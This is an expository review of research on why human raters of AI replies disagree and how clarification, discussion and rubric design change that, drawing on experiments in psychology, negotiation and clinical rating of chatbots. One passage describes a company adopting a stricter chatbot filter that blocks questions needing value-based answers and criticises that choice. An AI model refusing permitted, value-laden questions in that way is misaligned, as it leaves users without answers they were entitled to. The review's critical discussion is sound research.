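In the human experiment, participants watched 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, one group saw a video of the car driving well and overtaking safely, a second saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed data from 46 in each group.

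People who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on less certain answers could be different.

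Dandekar and colleagues interpret the shift as a change in beliefs about the car, citing the less favourable comments about its driving from participants who saw the crash. But a crash may also remind people how bad crashes are, and someone who now cares more about safety would choose the cautious car even without thinking less of its abilities. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants weren't asked for a forecast, such as how often the car would crash on each route.

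The result still matters in practice because one short video changed the preference data. The researchers recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations, or regularly showing them what the current version does. A chatbot developer could do something similar. A rater who likes detailed medical answers may assume that the model will usually get the details right, and learning its actual error rate might change the rater's mind. It is not yet known whether the effect carries over from driving to text.

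### How observers judge causal and moral disputes

In research on organisations, *Decoding cultural conflicts* (Koçak, Puranam and Yegin, 2023) similarly distinguishes *causal codes*, which are beliefs about what leads to what, from *moral codes*, which are views about what is desirable. The paper uses "moral" broadly enough to include a preference for higher profits. It examines whether outsiders can tell the two kinds of dispute apart, and whether outsiders expect one to be harder to resolve.

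In the first study, 95 people in the United States read a short conversation between two managers about opening a day-care centre at work. In the causal version, one manager expected it to reduce absenteeism, and the other warned of legal liability. In the moral version, one called it the right thing to do, and the other thought it was unfair to employees without children. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the managers disagreed about consequences and how much they disagreed about values.

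Readers of the causal version gave average ratings of 4.08 for disagreement about consequences and 2.15 for disagreement about values. Readers of the moral version gave 3.26 and 3.54. So readers noticed the difference between the versions, but those who read the moral one saw almost as much disagreement about consequences as about values. The causal version is also less clearly causal than its label suggests. The managers might agree that a day-care centre could both reduce absenteeism and create liability but disagree about which matters more, in which case their dispute would be about values.

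The 95 participants expected both disputes to be about equally easy to resolve. The second study used a day-care scenario and another about technology to cut emissions. This time participants read what each manager privately thought, so they didn't have to infer the source of the dispute. In a first attempt with 463 people, participants didn't judge moral disputes harder to resolve overall, and when asked how difficult it would be to reach an agreement, they rated causal disputes as harder.

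Koçak and colleagues then ran another study with 475 people, measuring expectations in more detail. This time, participants expected moral disputes to be less likely than causal ones to end in agreement and more likely to cause tension, anger and avoidance. They were most pessimistic when the managers disagreed about both causes and values. In the day-care scenario alone, however, the difference between moral and causal disputes was significant only for avoidance.

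Together, the results moderately support the idea that people expect value conflicts to be harder to resolve, but they can't show that such conflicts are harder, because the managers were fictional and participants only predicted what would happen to the managers. These expectations could still affect a real dispute, since a mediator who thinks a conflict is hopeless may not try to settle it.

When participants had no information about why the managers disagreed, they suspected different causal beliefs (3.94) more than different values (3.50). Koçak and colleagues see some advantage in this tendency. They suggest, while acknowledging that the idea may be controversial, that mediators could present a dispute as mainly causal when its source is unclear, because people would then try harder to resolve it. This advice is risky for preference data, because a developer could spend months collecting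 evidence about how a reply affects users when the raters never disagreed about those effects.

### Language models as diagnosticians of conflict

A developer with a large dataset may want to use a language model to diagnose the disputes in it. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024), in *LLMs as mediators*, repeated the first day-care study with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both could distinguish causal from moral disagreement. But when the managers disagreed about values, both models reported more causal disagreement and less moral disagreement than people did. For GPT-4, the gap was largest when the questions asked specifically about the day-care centre rather than in general terms.

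People already overlook some value conflict in that conversation. If a developer sorted disputes with a model that overlooks even more, they would send some value conflicts to fact-finding, which could not settle them.

These models are now old, and newer research has mostly examined the broader task of mediation. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) found that language models were promising but uneven at mediating online arguments, with GPT and Claude models ahead of open-source ones. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tested models on conflicts between people from different cultures. The models identified the right moment to intervene less than 33% of the time, although further training on examples improved this. A model could diagnose a disagreement correctly and still intervene at the wrong time, so these results don't establish whether the bias towards causal explanations has disappeared.

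### Five kinds of premise in debates about AI risk

*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Nghi Truong, applies language models to real arguments. The researchers collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks and effects of AI between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and produced the final version. The result was 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each. There are five types of premise:

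- *factual*, about what is or was the case
- *forecast*, about what will happen
- *causal*, about what leads to what
- *definitional*, about what a term covers
- *evaluative*, about what is good or bad

The models then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They marked a disagreement as a root if it would remain even if the others were resolved. The table shows how common four of the types were among root disagreements, but the evaluative figure for relationships covers all disagreements.

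| Topic | Causal | Forecast | Factual | Evaluative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whether AI threatens human survival | 40.1% | 25.7% | 19.0% | 11.1% |
| What AI will do to jobs | 37.8% | 47.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| What AI will do to human relationships | 42.3% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 33.4% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread, which is a causal question, and about whether a change that is good on average still calls for urgent help for those it harms, which is a question of values.

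In the debate about relationships, Eugenia Kuyda, who makes AI companions, argues that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't contest her measurements but prefers real human contact, so more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement. Values played a larger part in this debate than in the other two, but the sample was small, and evaluative disagreements weren't significantly more common than the share of evaluative premises would predict.

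Many people who seemed to disagree about relationships weren't contradicting each other. The models rated the two conclusions as incompatible in only 25.7% of optimist-pessimist pairs, compared with 82.0% on survival. A person can consistently believe that AI companions comfort lonely people and draw others away from their friends. A developer who sorted these speakers into two camps would greatly overstate the conflict.

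An analysis of text could miss disagreements about values because speakers often leave their values unstated. In the study, speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises implicit, compared with about 9% of factual ones, and the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. The researchers reply that the models did recover these premises, so disagreements over unstated values could still be detected. They also cite a separate project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk talked for months. That project also traced the experts' disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs.

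The second reply is stronger, though it covers only some of the topics. The first depends on how well the models fill in missing values, and GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4.1, understated moral disagreement in the day-care test. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked how the models had broken up each argument, not whether the models had correctly classified the disagreements between speakers.

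Raters' written reasons probably leave out values too. A rater who writes "this reply would frighten the user" predicts an effect but doesn't say how bad it would be, or whether it would be worth it if the reply got the user to a doctor. Another rater may agree with the prediction and still prefer the reply. A developer who reads only the first rater's reason could then think the two disagree about what frightens people.

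## Clarifying the question and measuring again

A developer who isn't sure why two raters disagree can test a guess. If they seem to expect different effects from a reply, the developer can tell both of them what usually happens to users who receive it, and then ask them to choose again. Done properly, this is a small experiment:

1. Measure how much raters disagree about a set of items.
2. Supply one missing thing, such as a definition, a fact or the earlier part of a conversation.
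3. Measure the disagreement again in the same way.
4. Compare the change with that in a second group, which judged the same items twice and received nothing new.

Suppose a developer randomly divides raters into two groups, clarifies the question for only one of them, and counts how often two raters in the same group choose different replies. The second group is needed because disagreement can fall without any clarification, as it did with the Estonian texts. If the developer clarifies the question by supplying a definition and a fact together, nobody can tell which of them helped.

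| Group | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received a definition of "harmful" | 45% | 25% | −20 points |
| Only reconsidered | 45% | 37% | −8 points |

The best estimate of the definition's effect is 12 points. Without the second group, the developer would have credited it with 20.

Even with a comparison group, raters who receive a clarification may also learn which answer the developer wants. In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve people labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles, then revised their labels after seeing reference answers. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The researchers warn that the second figure measures how people responded to the reference, not how well they agree independently. A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring again on new items that the clarification covers but doesn't answer.

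### Measuring doubt and disagreement separately

A developer has to decide what information is missing before supplying it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) base that decision on the difference between *ambiguity*, where individual raters are unsure how to judge an item, and *disagreement* between raters. Ordinary scores don't separate the two. A rater who gives a comment 5 out of 10 for toxicity may be certain of the 5, or may find anything from 2 to 8 acceptable.

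They therefore ask each rater for a range. The rater compares the item with examples already placed on the scale, and marks the lowest and highest positions that seem acceptable. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges:

M_a = (1/N) Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Here N is the number of raters, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper ends of rater i's range on a scale from 0 to 1. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap. The share of rater i's range that rater j's range covers is

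O(i, j) = max(min(uᵢ, uⱼ) − max(lᵢ, lⱼ), 0) / (uᵢ − lᵢ)

Wide ranges often overlap by chance, so Chen and Zhang subtract the width of j's range, which is their estimate of the overlap if j had placed it at random:

M_d = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ [O(i, j) − (uⱼ − lⱼ)]

A positive result means that the ranges overlap less than expected by chance. Suppose three raters judge how toxic two comments are.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
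|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comment A | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Comment B | 0.1–0.7 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

On comment A, raters 1 and 2 each cover half of the other's range, so the sum for each is (0.5 − 0.2) + (0 − 0.2) = 0.1. Rater 3's range overlaps with neither of theirs, which gives a sum of −0.4. The three sums total −0.2, and dividing by three and reversing the sign gives 0.07. All three raters are fairly sure, but rater 3 differs from the others, so a discussion might help. On comment B, everyone is unsure, so more context might help.

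The correction for chance is too small when ranges are wide. A range has to fit on the scale, so two ranges of width 0.6 always cover at least a third of each other. If raters placed them at random, they would overlap by 78% on average instead of 60%. Three random ranges of that width would have an average disagreement score of −0.36, the same as comment B, so comment B's score is not evidence that its raters agree. Anything that makes raters more certain can raise the disagreement score, even if the middle of everyone's range stays the same.

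### What context and guidelines changed

Chen and Zhang tried the method on 50 word pairs, which people rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which people rated for toxicity. For each task, one group of 25 people rated items with nothing added, a second group of 25 saw context, and a third group of 25 saw extra guidelines. Each person rated ten items, so each item got about five ratings per condition.

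The context was either a sentence using each word or the comment a Wikipedia user was replying to. The guidelines came from 40 other people, who discussed their disagreements in groups of two or three and then proposed rules for future raters. One rule was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which settles a question about values as much as it explains the word "toxic".

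| Items | What raters received | Measure | Word pairs | Comments |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Most ambiguous 10% | Context | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Most disputed 10% | Guidelines | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| All | Context | Disagreement | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The reductions in the first two rows were statistically significant, but each rests on only five items, chosen for their extreme scores. New raters would probably have given these items less extreme scores anyway, and there was no control group of new raters who saw them unchanged. The mismatched treatments partly make up for the missing control group. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement about the most disputed ones. If the scores had only moved back towards the average, both treatments should have appeared to work on both kinds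 of item.

The increases in the last row were not significant by the researchers' standard of p < 0.01, although the one for comments came fairly close (p = 0.026). Chen and Zhang suggest that seeing the earlier comment may have brought out different ideas of what is toxic. Context also made raters more certain across all items, which could have raised the disagreement score by itself.

Clarifying a question can usefully increase uncertainty. The pair "bank" and "money" became more ambiguous when raters saw a sentence about a man sitting on a river bank. Earlier raters had presumably all thought of a financial bank, and their confidence depended on that assumption. A developer who wanted clarification only to reduce uncertainty would count this result as a failure.

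The full proposal is to choose each item's treatment based on its scores. Chen and Zhang simulated this by using the ratings with context for the most ambiguous 10% of items, the ratings with guidelines for the most disputed 10%, and the original ratings for the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The simulation replaced the ratings for at most a fifth of the items, so it had little chance of detecting an improvement.

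### Letting raters talk it over

Raters can also clarify things for each other. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied this with 316 online workers and two tasks. In one, workers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, without a definition of sarcasm. In the other, they decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place, with written definitions of both relations.

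The workers first labelled ten texts alone. Software then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds of written chat, and every member privately chose a label again. They could also answer "irresolvable", which made it easier not to give in. However, workers had some reason to converge, because they were offered a bonus of $0.50 per text if the whole group chose the expert answer.

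After some workers dropped out, 308 groups remained. In 206 of them, two people disagreed with a third, and the other 102 were pairs who disagreed. The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same one of the two labels. They then fitted a logistic regression to see what predicted resolution. The last column converts its coefficients into odds.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
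|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone called the case subjective, compared with nobody | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| Everyone blamed contradictory evidence, compared with nobody | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| Everyone blamed a fuzzy definition, compared with nobody | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| Members wrote equal amounts, compared with one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 0.23 |
| Two against one, compared with one against one | −0.67 | 0.51 |
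| Sarcasm task, compared with the relation task | 0.61 (not significant) | 1.84 |

Workers gave the reasons in the first three rows after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree. Miscommunication over a fuzzy definition was not necessarily easy to fix once workers had noticed it, because they had no authority to choose a definition. One of them explained a lasting disagreement with "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm."

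Groups were more likely to agree when one person did most of the writing. A disagreement may therefore disappear because one person dominated the conversation, and a developer who looks only at the final labels would mistake this for successful clarification. But participation can also be unequal because someone overlooked a detail and one message was enough to point it out, whereas people who firmly disagree both have a lot to write. Among resolved cases with a known answer, groups with equal participation were also less likely to choose correctly, so the person who wrote most may often have been right. Disputes about values have no known answer against which to check this.

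Schaekermann and colleagues found no sign that minorities simply gave in. In groups split two against one, the original majority prevailed about half the time. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so majorities could still have won far more often than minorities.

The study also had two small comparison groups. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their labels without any new information, and in the other, 26 workers learned how others had voted but couldn't discuss it. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers who discussed the sentences became significantly more accurate, but neither comparison group did. This is good evidence that discussion helped people find correct answers. It doesn't show how many disagreements would have disappeared after a second look, because the comparison covered only accuracy and excluded anyone who had switched to "irresolvable".

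### Interpreting the second measurement

Even with a good comparison group, each result has more than one possible explanation.

| Disagreement, relative to the comparison group | Encouraging explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | The missing information had divided some raters | Raters copied the expected answer or gave in to somebody |
| Stays the same | The developer can rule out that cause | Raters ignored, misunderstood or disbelieved the information |
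| Rises | The information exposed a difference that a shared assumption had hidden | The new wording confused people |

The test is best at finding causes of disagreement that clarification can remove. It can't prove that a value conflict exists, because the developer may have supplied the wrong fact or left another word undefined. Each failed clarification makes a value conflict more likely if raters took in the information, which a developer can check by asking raters to restate a definition or make a new forecast.

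It also helps to track individual raters. Suppose a fact about side effects persuades ten raters to switch from reply A to reply B, and ten others to switch from B to A. The overall split stays the same, even though the fact changed twenty raters' minds.

Clarification suits some disputes better than others. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' judgments of whether chatbots' replies to medical questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For 8,526 cases, a separate group process had recorded whether the user's question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, and whether medicine had no clear answer. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.01).

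Supplying the missing context might therefore reduce disagreement, although the study did not test this. The benefit could be small, since this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Three psychiatrists after calibration

The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study received some clarification in a 90-minute session, where they went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. Each then rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which of four language models had written each reply.

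The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor agreement. They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows four of the eight qualities, including those with the lowest and highest ICC.

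| Quality | ICC | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The ICC for all the ratings together was 0.269. The low figure for harm may be partly due to the replies, because most scores were near the top of the scale, leaving few differences for raters to agree about.

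Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of the replies that psychiatrist A gave a 4. C reserved high scores for chatbots that explicitly reminded the user they were an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues describe this as an irreducible conflict over the proper role of AI, which the psychiatrists' expertise could not settle because both positions are defensible in psychiatry.

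The interviews support that view, but the rubric probably added to the gap. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits neither description. C may have relied on the first half of the description of a 2, and A on the second. One more sentence in the rubric might have brought their scores together, even if they still disagreed about what chatbots should do.

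The evidence that C has a consistently strict outlook also has a problem. In the published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, but the researchers read C's high scores as a sign that C saw more harm than the others did. If the psychiatrists used the rubric as published, C saw the least potential harm, despite being strict about empathy and disclaimers.

Experts also had to guess who the user was. "I might imagine a different person than you do," one of them said. The same reply could help someone with a supportive family and harm someone who is isolated. Clarification could supply some details about the user, but not what happens to them months later.

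Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, because the psychiatrists had already discussed the rubric, more pressure to agree could produce conformity, and no blood test can establish which reply is good. These are reasonable concerns about discussion, but the study didn't test other kinds of clarification. The researchers could have described the user's age and circumstances and asked for new ratings. They also collected each rating only once, so they don't know how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves.

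### Agreement under a more detailed rubric

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on a similar subject. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety evaluation for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Six clinicians trained on its rubric, and three of them independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Their alpha was 0.77, and all three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases.

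*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that two clinicians using an earlier version of the rubric gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the topic. The developers then narrowed the questions and added a structure that leads raters from one question to the next. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that these changes helped language-model judges agree with clinicians. The changes may also have helped the clinicians agree with one another, but no comparison group kept the old rubric, so the clinicians' training could explain some of the improvement.

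Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items. The form had already settled a question that divided A and C, by classing a chatbot's failure to remind the user that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but unlikely to cause harm. Clinicians can apply that rule whether they consider the reminder essential or pointless. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which develops VERA-MH, and may have shared its approach. Their agreement is good evidence that experts can apply a detailed rubric consistently, but not that they would have chosen the same rubric.

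### Whether to reduce variation at all

Some researchers think the right amount of variation depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, focus on systems whose decisions users need to accept, such as filters for toxic content. They distinguish *noise*, which comes from mistakes and unclear instructions, from *signal*, which comes from raters' experiences and beliefs. They treat all disagreement on an objective task, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, as noise. For subjective tasks, they recommend that developers remove noise with training, short sessions and pilot studies, and keep the disagreement that remains.

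They warn against defining a subjective concept too tightly. In one case they retell, researchers who wanted high agreement about violence on television got their raters to agree by using a definition that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them that way.

Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how hard their advice is to apply. A company had to choose between two filters for questions to a chatbot. On 7,795 questions from PRISM, the stricter filter blocked 988 that the other let through. The researchers asked 80 people, chosen to resemble the chatbot's users, to judge 50 of the disputed questions. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.21), but in most of their answers, people judged that the question called for a subjective or value-based response, so the researchers recommended the stricter filter.

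The participants hadn't said the chatbot should refuse such questions. Someone can recognise that a question about abortion involves values and still want an answer. The recommendation also follows the average response, so people who disagreed with it had no effect on the final choice, although the researchers regard their disagreement as signal.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that developers should preserve legitimate differences between raters as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not this improves a model's performance, because these differences embody the diversity of human values. The paper recommends that developers recruit varied raters, collect several kinds of feedback and publish every individual judgment. Where an institution can make only one decision, the paper suggests recording the dissent, as courts do.

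They accept that some variation is error, which better training and clearer guidelines should reduce, but concede that nobody can yet separate errors reliably from legitimate differences. Written reasons help, but don't fully solve the problem. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) takes a third position, treating disagreement that follows race, gender or party as irreducible, and disagreement caused by poor material or task design as resolvable. That rule is too simple, since two groups may also differ because they understand a word differently.

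The two sides agree about clear errors and clear differences in values. They differ mainly on what to do by default when the cause is unknown. A developer who reduces variation too eagerly may erase a minority's values, while one who preserves all of it may train a model on people's misreadings. The first mistake seems worse for replies to suicidal users, and the second for questions with a checkable answer.

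A developer can clarify a question without losing the original variation in answers by storing each rater's first answer, the information the rater then received, and the second answer. If a new guideline later turns out to have imposed one side's values, the developer will still have the first answers.

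## Conflicts that end when a misunderstanding is cleared up

If two raters stop disagreeing once they receive a missing fact or definition, their conflict was at least partly mistaken. Psychologists have studied mistaken conflicts since the 1960s, mostly in negotiations, political disputes and joint judgments. They have found that people often expect more conflict than there is, and that people can keep disagreeing even after their views have converged.

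### Deutsch's six types

In *The Resolution of Conflict* (1973), the social psychologist Morton Deutsch sorted conflicts into six types by comparing what people think they are fighting about with what actually divides them. The rater examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Veridical | The conflict is real, and both sides see it correctly | A journalist and a newspaper reader disagree about whether a chatbot should retell paywalled articles |
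| Contingent | The conflict is real, but a change that neither side has thought of would remove it | One rater wants long answers and another wants short ones, and a length setting would satisfy both |
| Displaced | The right people are arguing about the wrong issue | Two raters argue about a reply's tone, but what divides them is whether a chatbot should discuss politics at all |
| Misattributed | The wrong people are in conflict, usually about the wrong issue | Raters in two countries blame each other's culture, but the developer sent them different instructions |
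| Latent | A conflict exists, but nobody has noticed it | Two raters endorse "respect religion", and no item has yet made them choose between a believer and someone leaving the faith |
| False | Nothing divides the two sides except a misunderstanding | Two raters read "helpful" differently and would choose the same reply if they knew which sense the developer meant |

Clarification can end a false conflict, or a contingent one if somebody offers the missing option. But clarifying a displaced or latent conflict brings a real dispute into the open, so a developer may see more disagreement afterwards. In *A Comprehensive Mapping of Conflict and Conflict Resolution*, Sandole considers whether a mediator should point out a latent conflict when the people involved may resent it. He would raise it early, starting with the more powerful side, because it is likely to escalate later. A developer can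 do something similar by writing test items that make raters choose between two things they have endorsed.

According to ADR Times' *Morton's Resolution Model*, a summary of the book, Deutsch thought false conflicts were uncommon because people quickly clear up misunderstandings. That is plausible for colleagues or neighbours, who can ask each other what they meant. Raters who never meet cannot do this, so the same misunderstanding can affect thousands of judgments.

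A false conflict can also become a real one. Sandole notes Deutsch's point that a dispute with no objective basis can create new motives and attitudes that give it one. The managers who refused to pay raters for low agreement may have caused this. If the instructions were ambiguous, the raters had no real conflict with anyone at first, but they had one with the managers once they lost their pay.

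### Positions and interests

Negotiation researchers distinguish a *position*, which is what someone demands, from an *interest*, which is why they want it. Roger Fisher and William Ury illustrated the difference in their 1981 book *Getting to Yes* with two sisters who quarrel over an orange. They cut it in half, although one wanted the fruit and the other only the peel, so each could have had everything she wanted. Mary Parker Follett, an early writer on management, had recommended solutions of this kind in the 1920s and called them "integration".

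Sandole admits that the orange is arguably a simplistic example, but argues that the idea can work in serious disputes. He cites the Åland Islands, where Finland kept sovereignty over a Swedish community that has its own legislature, flag and stamps. Only one country could own the islands, but sovereignty turned out to be separable from self-government.

A rater's click records which reply they prefer, but not why. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit. One rater prefers a reply that refuses to give legal advice, because the law may have changed. Another prefers a reply that answers, because many tenants can't afford a lawyer. A third reply that answers, gives the date of its information and names a free advice service might satisfy both raters, but neither can choose it if the developer shows them only the first two. Having raters write down their reasons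 would help the developer find that third reply.

Asking about interests is less useful when the disagreement is about facts. For these disputes, training materials from the Southern Rural Development Center (2023) recommend agreeing on which data matter and how to collect them, or asking an outside expert.

### Trading one issue for another

People with opposed interests can still both gain if they weigh the issues differently. Suppose a newspaper publisher and a group of readers negotiate a rule for how much of a paywalled article a chatbot may retell, and how soon after publication.

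The publisher cares mostly about timing, because most sales come in the first week. It assigns 80 points to a one-week delay and 20 to a two-sentence limit. The readers care mostly about content, so they assign 80 points to a full retelling and 20 to getting it on the day of publication. A halfway settlement on an issue earns half the points for that issue.

| Settlement | Publisher's points | Readers' points |
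|---|---:|---:|
| Full retelling, same day | 0 | 100 |
| Two sentences, after a week | 100 | 0 |
| Half the article, after half a week | 50 | 50 |
| Full retelling, after a week | 80 | 80 |
| Two sentences, same day | 20 | 20 |

The two sides want opposite things on each issue, but both do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about than if they split the difference. Negotiators call this *logrolling*. Each side prefers 80 to 50 on its own scale, so the benefit is clear without comparing the publisher's points with the readers'. Some conflict of interest remains, since the publisher would still rather have 100, but the stakes are much lower.

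Ordinary preference data would hide this trade. If raters judge length in one set of comparisons and timing in another, each set shows two camps and no room for agreement. The chatbot could even end up offering two sentences on the day of publication, the last row of the table, where each side wins the vote it cared less about. This would happen if the publisher's supporters narrowly outnumbered the readers' supporters among raters who judge length, and the readers' supporters outnumbered the publisher's among those who judge timing.

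To find the better settlement, a developer would have to ask raters how much each issue matters to them, or have them compare complete policies. Raters might exaggerate how much an issue matters, and some would refuse to trade one issue for another. *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* proposes that a conflict of interest intensifies when people explicitly base their positions on a difference in values.

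### Expecting the other side to want the opposite

Negotiators often miss such trades because they assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt them, a belief researchers call the *fixed pie*. Thompson and Hastie (1990, *Social perception in negotiation*) ran two studies to test whether this belief leads to bad agreements. Participants bargained over problems that allowed joint gains, and the researchers compared participants' beliefs about the other side's interests with the results they achieved.

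Most participants first expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise while negotiating, mainly in the first few minutes. Those who understood the other side better got better results, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), found the same initial belief in numerical estimates, rating scales and the comments of negotiators who thought aloud. Because all three measures showed the belief, it is unlikely to be a product of how the researchers asked about it.

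The evidence linking understanding to earnings is less conclusive. Skilled negotiators may both learn faster and bargain better. If so, teaching others that the pie isn't fixed would help less than the correlation suggests. In the companion paper, though, a false belief at the outset appeared to do little harm if the negotiator dropped it soon enough.

Thompson and Hastie distinguished two seemingly unrelated mistakes. In a *fixed-sum error*, people wrongly assume that the other side shares their priorities. The publisher would make this error if it thought timing mattered most to the readers too. In an *incompatibility error*, people fail to notice that both sides want the same thing.

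Suppose the publisher and the readers both want chatbots to include every correction the newspaper has printed. The publisher assumes readers find corrections tedious, and the readers assume the publisher finds them embarrassing. They compromise on including only major corrections, which neither side wanted. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this the *lose–lose effect*. They combined the results of 32 experiments and found that such agreements were pervasive.

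Their review matters more than any single experiment because it shows that the effect did not depend on one bargaining exercise. Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), a newsletter article, illustrates how common the effect can be. In one experiment, both sides preferred the same outcome on two issues, yet 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of them. Even negotiators who did agree on it often mistakenly believed that they had beaten the other side.

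Correcting that belief may not be enough. Thompson and Hrebec report that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible. A developer who tells two groups of raters that they want the same thing should also check that the resulting rule gives it to them.

### Overestimating the other side's extremity

Political opponents make a related mistake when they exaggerate how differently the other side sees the facts. Psychologists call this *false polarization*. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) measured it by asking people for their own views and then asking them to guess each side's views.

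In one of their studies, students in an introductory psychology class judged whether five things would happen if US courts greatly restricted access to abortion. The researchers analysed the answers of 66 students who called themselves strongly pro-choice and 22 who called themselves strongly pro-life. The table shows how many in each group expected each consequence, and how large each group had guessed the gap between the two groups would be.

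| Expected consequence | Pro-choice | Pro-life | Actual gap | Pro-choice guess | Pro-life guess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| More women would die from illegal abortions | 100% | 82% | 18 | 61 | 42 |
| More children would be mistreated | 89% | 59% | 30 | 46 | 31 |
| Only rich women could get abortions | 46% | 36% | 10 | 29 | 18 |
| People would use more birth control | 44% | 73% | 29 | 21 | 17 |
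| Most unwanted babies would be adopted | 12% | 57% | 45 | 43 | 35 |

Pro-choice students greatly overestimated the gap for the three harms. They thought only a quarter of pro-life students expected more deaths, when more than four-fifths did. But for the two benefits, the actual gaps were slightly larger than both groups had guessed. False polarization therefore varies from question to question, and some of the factual disagreement was large and real.

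The other study concerned the death of Michael Griffith, a young Black man killed by a car in 1986 as he fled white attackers in the Howard Beach neighbourhood of New York. Twenty-three liberal, 20 conservative and 16 politically neutral Stanford students read a one-page account and judged whether statements about the case were true. The researchers combined 12 of the judgments into a score from 0 (most hostile to Griffith) to 100 (most hostile to his attackers).

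Liberals averaged 63 and conservatives 54, a gap of 9 points. Both groups had guessed a gap of about 36, and the neutral students had guessed 41. All three groups expected the average conservative to be more extreme than any of the 20 conservatives actually was.

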